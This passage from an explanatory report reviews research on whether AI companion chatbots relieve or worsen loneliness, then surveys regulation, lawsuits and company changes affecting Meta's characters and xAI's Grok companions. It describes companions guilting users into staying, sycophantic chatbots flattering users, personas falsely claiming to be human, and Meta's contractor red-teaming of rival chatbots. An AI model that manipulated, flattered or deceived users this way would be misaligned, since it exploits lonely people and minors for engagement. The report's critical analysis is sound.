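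His figure for friends is less reliable. Quartz thought it probably came from a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, in which 40% of American adults had three friends or fewer and 38% had five or more. That would give the typical adult about four. The Pixel Envy blog post *Meta’s A.I. Television* found a closer match in a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. In Pew's survey, 8% of adults, or roughly 20 million people, had no friends.

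Nobody appears to have tested Musk's bolder prediction that companions will raise the birth rate. The closest evidence is on how much time chatbot users spend with other people, and it suggests they spend slightly less.

Some users are sure that companions help. Vivian, who said talking to Grok's Valentine made her happier, told Conger that she already had a job, a routine and friends before she started using it, so companions don't appeal only to isolated people. Diego Garrido, another contented user, said he invested time in Ani "the same way I could invest my time with real people", which is what critics fear.

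*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,440 reviews of Replika and found that 19.5% mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, and the rest averaged 4.0. But disappointed users may have deleted the app without leaving a review.

### Relief after 15 minutes

De Freitas, who also led the study of how companion apps respond to goodbyes, has produced the best evidence that companions help. In one experiment, his team randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities. Some chatted with an AI companion called Jessie, and others chatted with Jessie after being told it was human. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after:

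| Activity | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatting with Jessie as an AI | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie and believing it was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The change for YouTube was not statistically significant. The groups had only 32 to 58 people each, too few to show whether Jessie or a human stranger helps more. In another experiment, with 1,381 people, Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an assistant using the same model, with instructions to be formal and unemotional, reduced it by 2.1. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. They rated Jessie 71 out of 100 for this and the assistant 25.

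The team also had 314 people chat with Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. Compared with 362 people who only reported their loneliness each day, they were about as lonely before chatting and less lonely afterward, and the gap between the groups didn't widen over the week. Jessie seems to have relieved loneliness only temporarily, with the feeling returning by the next day.

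That is still worth something to a person with nobody to talk to. It would also suit a company that wants daily use.

A human may relieve loneliness better than an AI companion over a longer period. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may explain part of the difference.

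### Why lonely users don't prove harm

Surveys often find that people who use companions are lonelier than people who don't. The largest recent one, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais* reports that in the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, these users had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely. If 25% of non-users were very lonely, for example, about 36% of users would be.

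Higher rates of loneliness among companion users could mean that companions make people lonely, but they would also appear if lonely people were more likely to try companions. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely ones try a companion but only 20% of the others do. Before the companion has affected anyone, 120 of its 260 users (46%) are lonely, compared with 24% of the 740 non-users. If it then ended loneliness for a quarter of its lonely users, 35% of all users would still be lonely, compared with 24% of non-users, and a survey would make a helpful product look harmful.

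Something else could also cause both loneliness and heavier chatbot use. A student who moves to a new city may lose touch with friends and have more empty evenings to fill with a chatbot. Researchers can adjust for age or country, but not for everything that makes a person lonely.

Andrew Dugan, who led Gallup's work on the survey, said it was still an open question whether loneliness leads young people to AI companions or AI companions reinforce it, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). In 14 of the countries, the survey also used non-random online samples, so the percentages may not represent all young people there.

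The survey suggests that most companion users have friends. In the median country, 93% of young people had a close friend they saw in person. If 7% have no such friend and 33% use AI as a companion, at most about a fifth of those users lack a close friend they see in person.

To separate cause from selection, researchers have to randomise who uses a chatbot, who stops using one, or how the chatbot behaves. The best-known trial shows that randomising something else isn't enough. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and had personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any subject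 they liked.

People who spent more time chatting ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But the participants chose how long to chat. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also ended up lonelier. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. No group went without a chatbot, so both changes could have been seasonal.

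The team's randomised comparisons are more reliable, and their results are mixed. For a given amount of use, people with either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavier use. People assigned personal conversations ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any subject. People with the expressive voice talked longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but this more engaging manner wasn't clearly worse for them.

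### What happens over weeks and months

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion Replika or play word games. The word games proved more habit-forming. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, though a trial this size could easily miss a small effect. People who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported bigger effects on their social lives, but that measure counted good and bad effects alike, so the result isn't evidence of harm.

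*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved like a companion by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal calculations at different strengths. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed warm interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal.

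At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people who had the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month than with the cold versions. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

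This weakens Zuckerberg's principle because it suggests that people can want more of a companion while enjoying it less, in which case their continued use would be a poor guide to its value. The finding doesn't show that the companion harmed them, since many harmless pastimes have no measurable effect on health after a month.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that chatbots can do harm when they readily affirm whatever users think. Over three weeks, people became nearly as likely to take personal problems to such a chatbot as to close friends and family, and they grew less satisfied with their real social lives. When given a choice, most people preferred the flattering chatbot because it made them feel most understood. Jessie was comforting for a similar reason, so a companion could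 comfort someone and also make spending time with friends feel like more effort.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking AI away. The researchers blocked AI assistants in the browsers of 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, randomly assigning them to a block of two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and it was still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. General mood and wellbeing did not change.

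Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. So even a chatbot that doesn't act as a friend may reduce human contact by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other.

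The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better. They had all agreed to give it up for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If each extra hour did harm, people who had used ChatGPT for more time each day should have benefited more from stopping, but they did not. People who had been using it for longer overall did benefit more.

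*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of actual companion users, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It had no random assignment. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to confide in it and use it for companionship later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing, even after accounting for their wellbeing a year earlier. The link between use and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for in-person contact.

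This fits the idea that companions do harm by replacing people. But the researchers measured current use, human contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so a person whose friends had moved away might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. Heavy use in the first survey predicted lower wellbeing only through continued heavy use, and the link was very weak. The happiest people and the heaviest users were also less likely to return for the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this as far as they could.

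If companions do harm mainly by replacing time with other people, the effect of an extra hour depends on what the user would have done instead. An hour that replaces television may do no harm, while an hour that replaces dinner with a friend probably does. A company that sets a target for time spent counts both hours as equally good. Meta also loses no advertising income when a chat replaces time with a friend, so advertising gives it no reason to prevent this.

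### Small averages and vulnerable people

Most of the average effects in these studies are small, but averages can hide serious harm to a few people, as they can in Meta's A/B tests. If a companion made 95 of every 100 users one point less lonely and the other five ten points lonelier, loneliness would still fall by almost half a point on average. A trial like Guingrich and Graziano's, with about 90 people using the companion, would include only four or five users who were harmed, and probably wouldn't detect the harm.

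*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, similarly treats dependence and the replacement of human contact as real harms for some groups, but ones that researchers have "not yet quantified as population-level causal effects". *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier work suggesting that heavy, emotionally dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly for people who lack human support. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who had used companion apps before became more dependent on ChatGPT, although this was only a correlation.

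People without human support are also the ones Zuckerberg most wants to help. The experiments don't show whether companions help them, because the participants were ordinary adults rather than people without friends. We can learn even less from them about someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who was probably too confused to have joined an online study.

The trials also tested small amounts of use. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. Vivian sometimes talks to Valentine for hours. A trial could better test the effects of heavy use by randomly assigning half of a companion's heavy users a daily limit and comparing them with the rest after a few months.

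Even less is known about teenagers. The trials of companions and of ChatGPT recruited adults, whose average age was about 40 in De Freitas's week-long experiment and in Fang's trial. Gallup surveyed teenagers but couldn't separate cause from selection. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends and settle quarrels, so replacing that practice might harm them more, but this hasn't been shown. Among the adults in Fang's trial, older people tended to become more dependent.

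Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign 14-year-olds to a flirtatious companion. Researchers could still pay willing teenagers to stop using one, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters in January 2026, so researchers with the data could also compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it.

### How much of this applies to Meta and xAI?

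None of these trials used Meta's AI characters or the Grok companions. Kirk and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 model but gave it their own range of personalities. Public evidence of how Ani or Valentine affects users comes mainly from individual accounts such as Vivian's and Carlos's, and those two suggest opposite effects.

Jessie was much gentler than Ani. For the week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues instructed Jessie to be caring and friendly without being overly enthusiastic, and filtered out explicit language. Each session lasted 15 minutes. Ani's jealousy, points and streaks give people reasons to return that have little to do with comfort, so Jessie's results probably make Ani look better than it is.

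Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm chatbots produced the most attachment, and that people liked the most intense ones less. Ani's declarations of love may put off many people who would have grown attached to a milder character. If so, some of Meta's ordinary friendly characters could keep more users than Ani does.

Meta's characters are harder to generalise about because they range from film guides to girlfriends. Some also claimed to be human. In De Freitas's first experiment, loneliness fell by 9.9 points among people who believed Jessie was human and by 6.8 among those who knew it was an AI. The first group was small and started lonelier, so the difference may mean nothing. If it is real, falsely claiming to be human makes a persona more comforting as well as more dangerous.

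Meta could have answered much of this question when it tested new versions of its characters' model on randomly chosen users. A few months later, it could have sent users of each version a short questionnaire about loneliness and time with friends, to see whether the version people used more also left them worse off. This wouldn't have isolated the effect of time, because the versions also gave different replies, but it would have covered actual users of Meta's characters.

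## What have regulators, courts and the companies changed?

American officials have acted against Meta and xAI mostly to protect children. By August 2026 a jury and a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay nearly $1 billion, and Meta had agreed to pay most of the other states at least $12 billion, chiefly over its social feeds. The new rules on chatbots mostly restrict what chatbots may say to minors or which minors may use them. Few of these rules affect what a company gains when someone keeps talking to its chatbot.

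### Questions from Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Senator Markey first asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots on 27 September 2023, the day the company introduced its first characters. He also asked whether Meta had studied how chatbots affected young users socially and emotionally. In a letter on 8 September 2025, he wrote that Meta had ignored that question, and he asked it again. He concluded that Meta was either hiding its research or not doing any. He accepted that well-trained and well-supervised chatbots might have benefits, but he wanted Meta to keep minors from using its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots were safe.

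Senator Hawley doesn't appear to have published any findings from the inquiry he opened in August 2025. On 25 August that year, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies including Meta and xAI. They cited the Reuters report on Meta's content standards and warned that they would hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children. A second group wrote to 13 technology companies in December, urging changes to their chatbots, according to a New Jersey notice in the Morristown Minute. Such letters have no legal force, but several states that signed them later went to court.

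The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has stronger powers and can require companies to answer its questions. On 11 September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. Outsiders have found the question about making money the hardest to answer.

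The commission doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff reported on the answers in September 2024. At that pace, its report on companions would come out in mid-2029.

### California's law and the bills that followed

California's SB 243, the best-known American law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes both Meta's characters and Ani. Its main requirements are these:

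- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is an AI.
- The company must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service.
- If the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuous chat to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
- It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing a known minor sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

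Of these, only the break reminder concerns how long people talk, and it is weak. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion for two and three-quarter hours every night will never see it. Neither will one who gave a false date of birth, unless the company knows their age some other way.

An early draft of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. This requirement could have covered Grok's points and streaks and Meta's proactive messages. Legislators removed it before passing the bill.

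NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington were largely modelled on California's SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to the industry. Technology companies played a large part in drafting many of the state bills. Some became law in 2026 with wording that exempts most of the popular chatbots. Such a law could cover a specialist companion app but not a persona inside a general product such as Grok, depending on how it defines a companion.

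At least one state bill addressed engagement. Washington's House Bill 2225, as introduced in January 2026, targeted "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, including prompting them to come back for emotional support and acting lonely or guilty when they tried to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found closely matching tactics in companion apps. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one against "encouraging use", because an investigator can repeatedly say goodbye to a chatbot and count how often it responds with these tactics.

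Congress has passed nothing on the subject. The bill that has gone furthest is the GUARD Act, which Senator Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The law firm Covington notes that these penalties would apply only if a company knew about the danger or recklessly disregarded it.

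The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it. In October an Associated Press article in Education Week said that children's AI bills still had a long way to go. Civil liberties and privacy groups object that the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The objection has some merit, because a company has to check everyone's age to keep minors out, so adults would have to prove theirs before confiding in a chatbot.

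Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a newer bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, with the California Democrat Adam Schiff on 23 June 2026. Curtis has spoken about dependence as well as content. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) quotes him as saying that parents deserve confidence that AI tools aren't "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence".

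### New Mexico's case against Meta

The lawsuit that made public Meta's internal messages about romantic chatbots went to trial in two parts. On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and misled the public about the risks to young users. It ordered the company to pay $375 million.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of testimony, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal claim that states have more often used against polluters and tobacco companies. Meta argued that it hadn't interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air. Biedscheid disagreed in his ruling of 6 August, comparing Meta's platforms to a factory and the harm to children to the factory's pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. $420 million of this is for treating the harm, according to Source NM's *New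 Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The two awards come to $942 million. Meta has said it will appeal.

The judge also ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized" interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from using them to simulate or discuss a sexualised interaction with a child (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The word "romantic" makes the order on children broader than the policy Meta's spokesman first described in 2025, which covered only sexualised content.

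The order applies only in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline for introducing the new measures (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Once in force, it lasts five years, and Meta must report on its progress twice a year (Source NM, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

Biedscheid limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on Meta's platforms, or about three hours a day, and restricted notifications. But he said he could not order Meta to change its algorithm, endless scrolling or video autoplay, because of Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought a federal law on children's privacy prevented him from ordering stricter age checks for young children.

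The judge was willing to restrict what Meta's chatbots say to children, although he thought the law protected how Meta ranks and presents its users' posts. Whatever his reasons, the result fits Evelyn Douek's distinction between hosting speech and producing it. If higher courts agree, states may find it easier to regulate chatbot personas than social media feeds.

### Did Meta settle for $17 billion or $18 billion?

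On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with most of the states that had accused it of encouraging excessive use among young people. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) values the main agreement, which covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to roughly $18 billion.

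But Meta may never pay that much. *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the main agreement guarantees only $12.1 billion over ten years. The other $5 billion depends on whether other large social media companies adopt similar protections. According to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026), Meta itself divides the $18 billion into $12.7 billion that it will certainly pay and $5.3 billion that depends on TikTok and YouTube. About $12.7 billion is therefore the best single figure for what Meta will pay.

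The guaranteed part of the main agreement averages $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join. Florida's attorney general called the settlement "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

The product changes may cost Meta more than the money. Under the agreement:

- Teenagers generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift the limit.
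- They can't use either app between midnight and 6 a.m.
- Meta must limit notifications at night and during school hours.
- It must offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised, and hide like counts by default.
- It must strengthen its age checks.

An independent auditor with access to Meta's data and staff will check compliance, and most of the obligations last ten years. Meta didn't admit wrongdoing. The judge signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), and Meta has six months, until late February 2027, to change its products.

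These limits on use are much stronger than anything in the chatbot laws. They are also stronger than Biedscheid's, since two hours a day is about 60 hours a month. The states also got a feed without personalisation by settling, while Biedscheid thought he had no power to change Meta's algorithm.

The settlement leaves chatbots out, though. The terms that JURIST lists all concern the two social networks, and a limit on those wouldn't stop a teenager from talking to Meta AI on WhatsApp or in its own app. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that it isn't as simple as limiting AI to two hours a day, because teenagers also use it for things like tutoring. That is a good argument against limiting a general assistant, but it's much less persuasive for a companion persona, since a company could limit time with Ani without limiting homework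 help.

### The lawsuits against Musk's companies

In January 2026, people on X were using Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter that gave it five days to confirm what it was doing about this (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). More than 20 other attorneys general wrote to xAI that month to demand that it stop Grok from making such images, remove existing ones and let X's users block edits to their pictures (Michigan Attorney General, *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI*, 2026).

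None of those demands concerned companions. Baltimore's lawsuit in March was also about images, but the city asked the court to make xAI change design features of Grok that the city called "exploitative," according to Stempel (2026). Musk had said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

New Mexico brought a broader case on 1 December 2026, when Torrez sued xAI, X, SpaceX and Musk personally in the same Santa Fe court where he had beaten Meta. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (Vikram, 2026) quotes the state's complaint, which alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of people in New Mexico, including real children, without their consent. The state also says employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company.

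Most of the complaint seems to be about these images, but part of it concerns companionship. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026), the state alleges that Grok and X were designed to attract and keep minors, including children under 13, for example through homework help and conversations that simulate friendship, empathy and trust. It also alleges that children revealed their names, ages, feelings and health in these conversations, and that the companies stored and analysed what they said and made money from it by improving their model.

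This allegation covers Grok in general, not Ani or any other companion. It is still the closest either New Mexico case comes to the idea that a company might simulate friendship to keep people talking. It would be hard to prove from screenshots alone, but if the case goes ahead, Torrez can demand xAI's internal records, as he did with Meta. Those might show whether "user active seconds" influenced the companions.

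New Mexico is asking for a permanent injunction, the companies' profits from the conduct and $5,000 for each wilful violation, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). The state also accuses the companies of failing to enforce age verification. No court has ruled on these claims.

### What Meta changed

Meta first responded to the Reuters report by changing what its chatbots would say. On 29 August 2025 it announced the interim rules on self-harm, eating disorders and romance, and said teenagers would be able to use only characters that promoted education and creativity. In October it promised parents a way to turn off private chats with characters, a control that the leaders of its generative AI group had reportedly refused in 2024.

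In January 2026, before testing whether parents would use the switch, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters until it had a new version ready. The suspension covered people who had registered as teenagers and people whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers, which partly fixes the problem of children who sign up with a false date of birth.

Meta doesn't appear to have restored teenagers' access to its characters since suspending it. It has also stopped everyone from making new characters, so it may have lost interest in restoring that access. The suspension gave Markey about half of what he had first asked for more than two years earlier, because teenagers could still use Meta's assistant.

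Meta's later safeguards deal with its Meta AI assistant. In April 2026 Meta began showing parents who supervise a teenager's account which topics the teenager had raised with the assistant in its apps. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta extended this to the separate Meta AI app on 5 October. Parents see topics from the past seven days but not the conversations. They can also choose a stricter setting that limits what the assistant will discuss.

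In July Meta started alerting supervising parents when a chat suggests that their child may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta said it would rather send too many than too few, according to *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026). This improves on how Meta AI handled self-harm in Common Sense Media's tests in the summer of 2025.

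Both tools work only if a parent has set up supervision. The topic reports also don't show how often or how late a teenager talks to Meta AI, which a worried parent would want to know. "Friendship" would be listed whether the teenager asked one question about a quarrel or talked until three in the morning every night that week.

Meta also tested its competitors' safeguards. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) relays a WIRED investigation into a project called Cannes, in which hundreds of contractors posed as under-18s and tried to get harmful answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. In a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts WIRED reviewed, hundreds were about suicide or self-harm and at least 239 were about sex or romance. Meta called this routine safety work, and companies do need to know how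 their products compare. The subjects WIRED listed, such as drugs and eating disorders, all concerned content. Testing whether a chatbot lets a child leave a conversation would have needed different prompts, such as "I have to go to bed."

### What xAI changed

xAI has changed much less that affects companions. It doesn't appear to have announced any new restriction on Ani, or any age check stronger than asking for a date of birth. If anything, by one blogger's account, it had loosened the companions' scoring and free limits by April 2026.

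xAI had less reason to act than Meta, because nearly all the public anger at Grok was about images. Common Sense Media's finding that Good Rudi drifted into explicit talk came out in the same month as the scandal and got far less attention from state governments.

OpenAI introduced accounts for teenagers in August 2026 that ban romantic chats and any suggestion that ChatGPT has personal feelings for the user, Education Week reported. A similar rule at xAI would stop it from offering most of its Grok companions to teenagers.

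### Which measures affect the reward for longer use?

The table sorts the main measures by what they act on. Some appear more than once.

| Acts on | Measure | Whom it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Meta's interim rules and revised guidelines, 2025 | Minors using Meta's chatbots |
| Content | New Mexico's order on romantic and sexualised chats | Mainly minors in New Mexico; under appeal |
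| Content | SB 243's rules on suicide and sexual material | Users in California, with extra rules for known minors |
| Age | Meta's suspension of its characters | Teenagers |
| Age | GUARD Act's ban on companions | Minors, if it passes |
| Disclosure | SB 243's notice that the chatbot is an AI | Users in California who might be misled |
| Disclosure | GUARD Act's notice | All users, if it passes |
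| Disclosure | Meta's topic reports and alerts | Parents who supervise an account |
| Longer use | SB 243's break reminder | Known minors in California |
| Longer use | Washington's House Bill 2225, as introduced | Minors in Washington |
| Longer use | Time limits in the states' settlement and in New Mexico | Teenagers on Facebook and Instagram |

Rules on content can indirectly affect how much people use a persona. If flirting keeps people talking, a ban on flirting with minors makes the persona less engaging for minors. But a company can comply and still train the persona to end each reply with a question, or to bring up something else when the user tries to leave, because a content filter would not flag either behavior.

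Once a teenager has used up a two-hour daily limit, Meta gains nothing that day by making them want a third hour. Below the limit, Meta's incentive is the same as before, and a teenager who spends 50 minutes a day on Instagram could more than double that before the limit had any effect.

Banning minors from companions completely removes the reward for the people it keeps out. Meta has done this for teenagers by suspending their access to its characters, though no law required it. The suspension is the strongest measure now in force on either company's personas, but Meta could end it at any time in most of the country.

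Washington's bill instead names some of the techniques that prolong conversations and would ban them, while still letting companies profit from long conversations. The rule could work for pleading and guilt, which are easy to recognise in a transcript. It would be harder to apply to a model trained on annotators' choices to be slightly more engaging in every reply, as the model behind Meta's characters was.

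None of the measures in the table restricts training a persona for engagement or using adults' chats to choose their ads. The measures give adults very little protection, mainly the notice in SB 243. A label did little to protect Thongbue Wongbandue once the chatbot had told him it was real.
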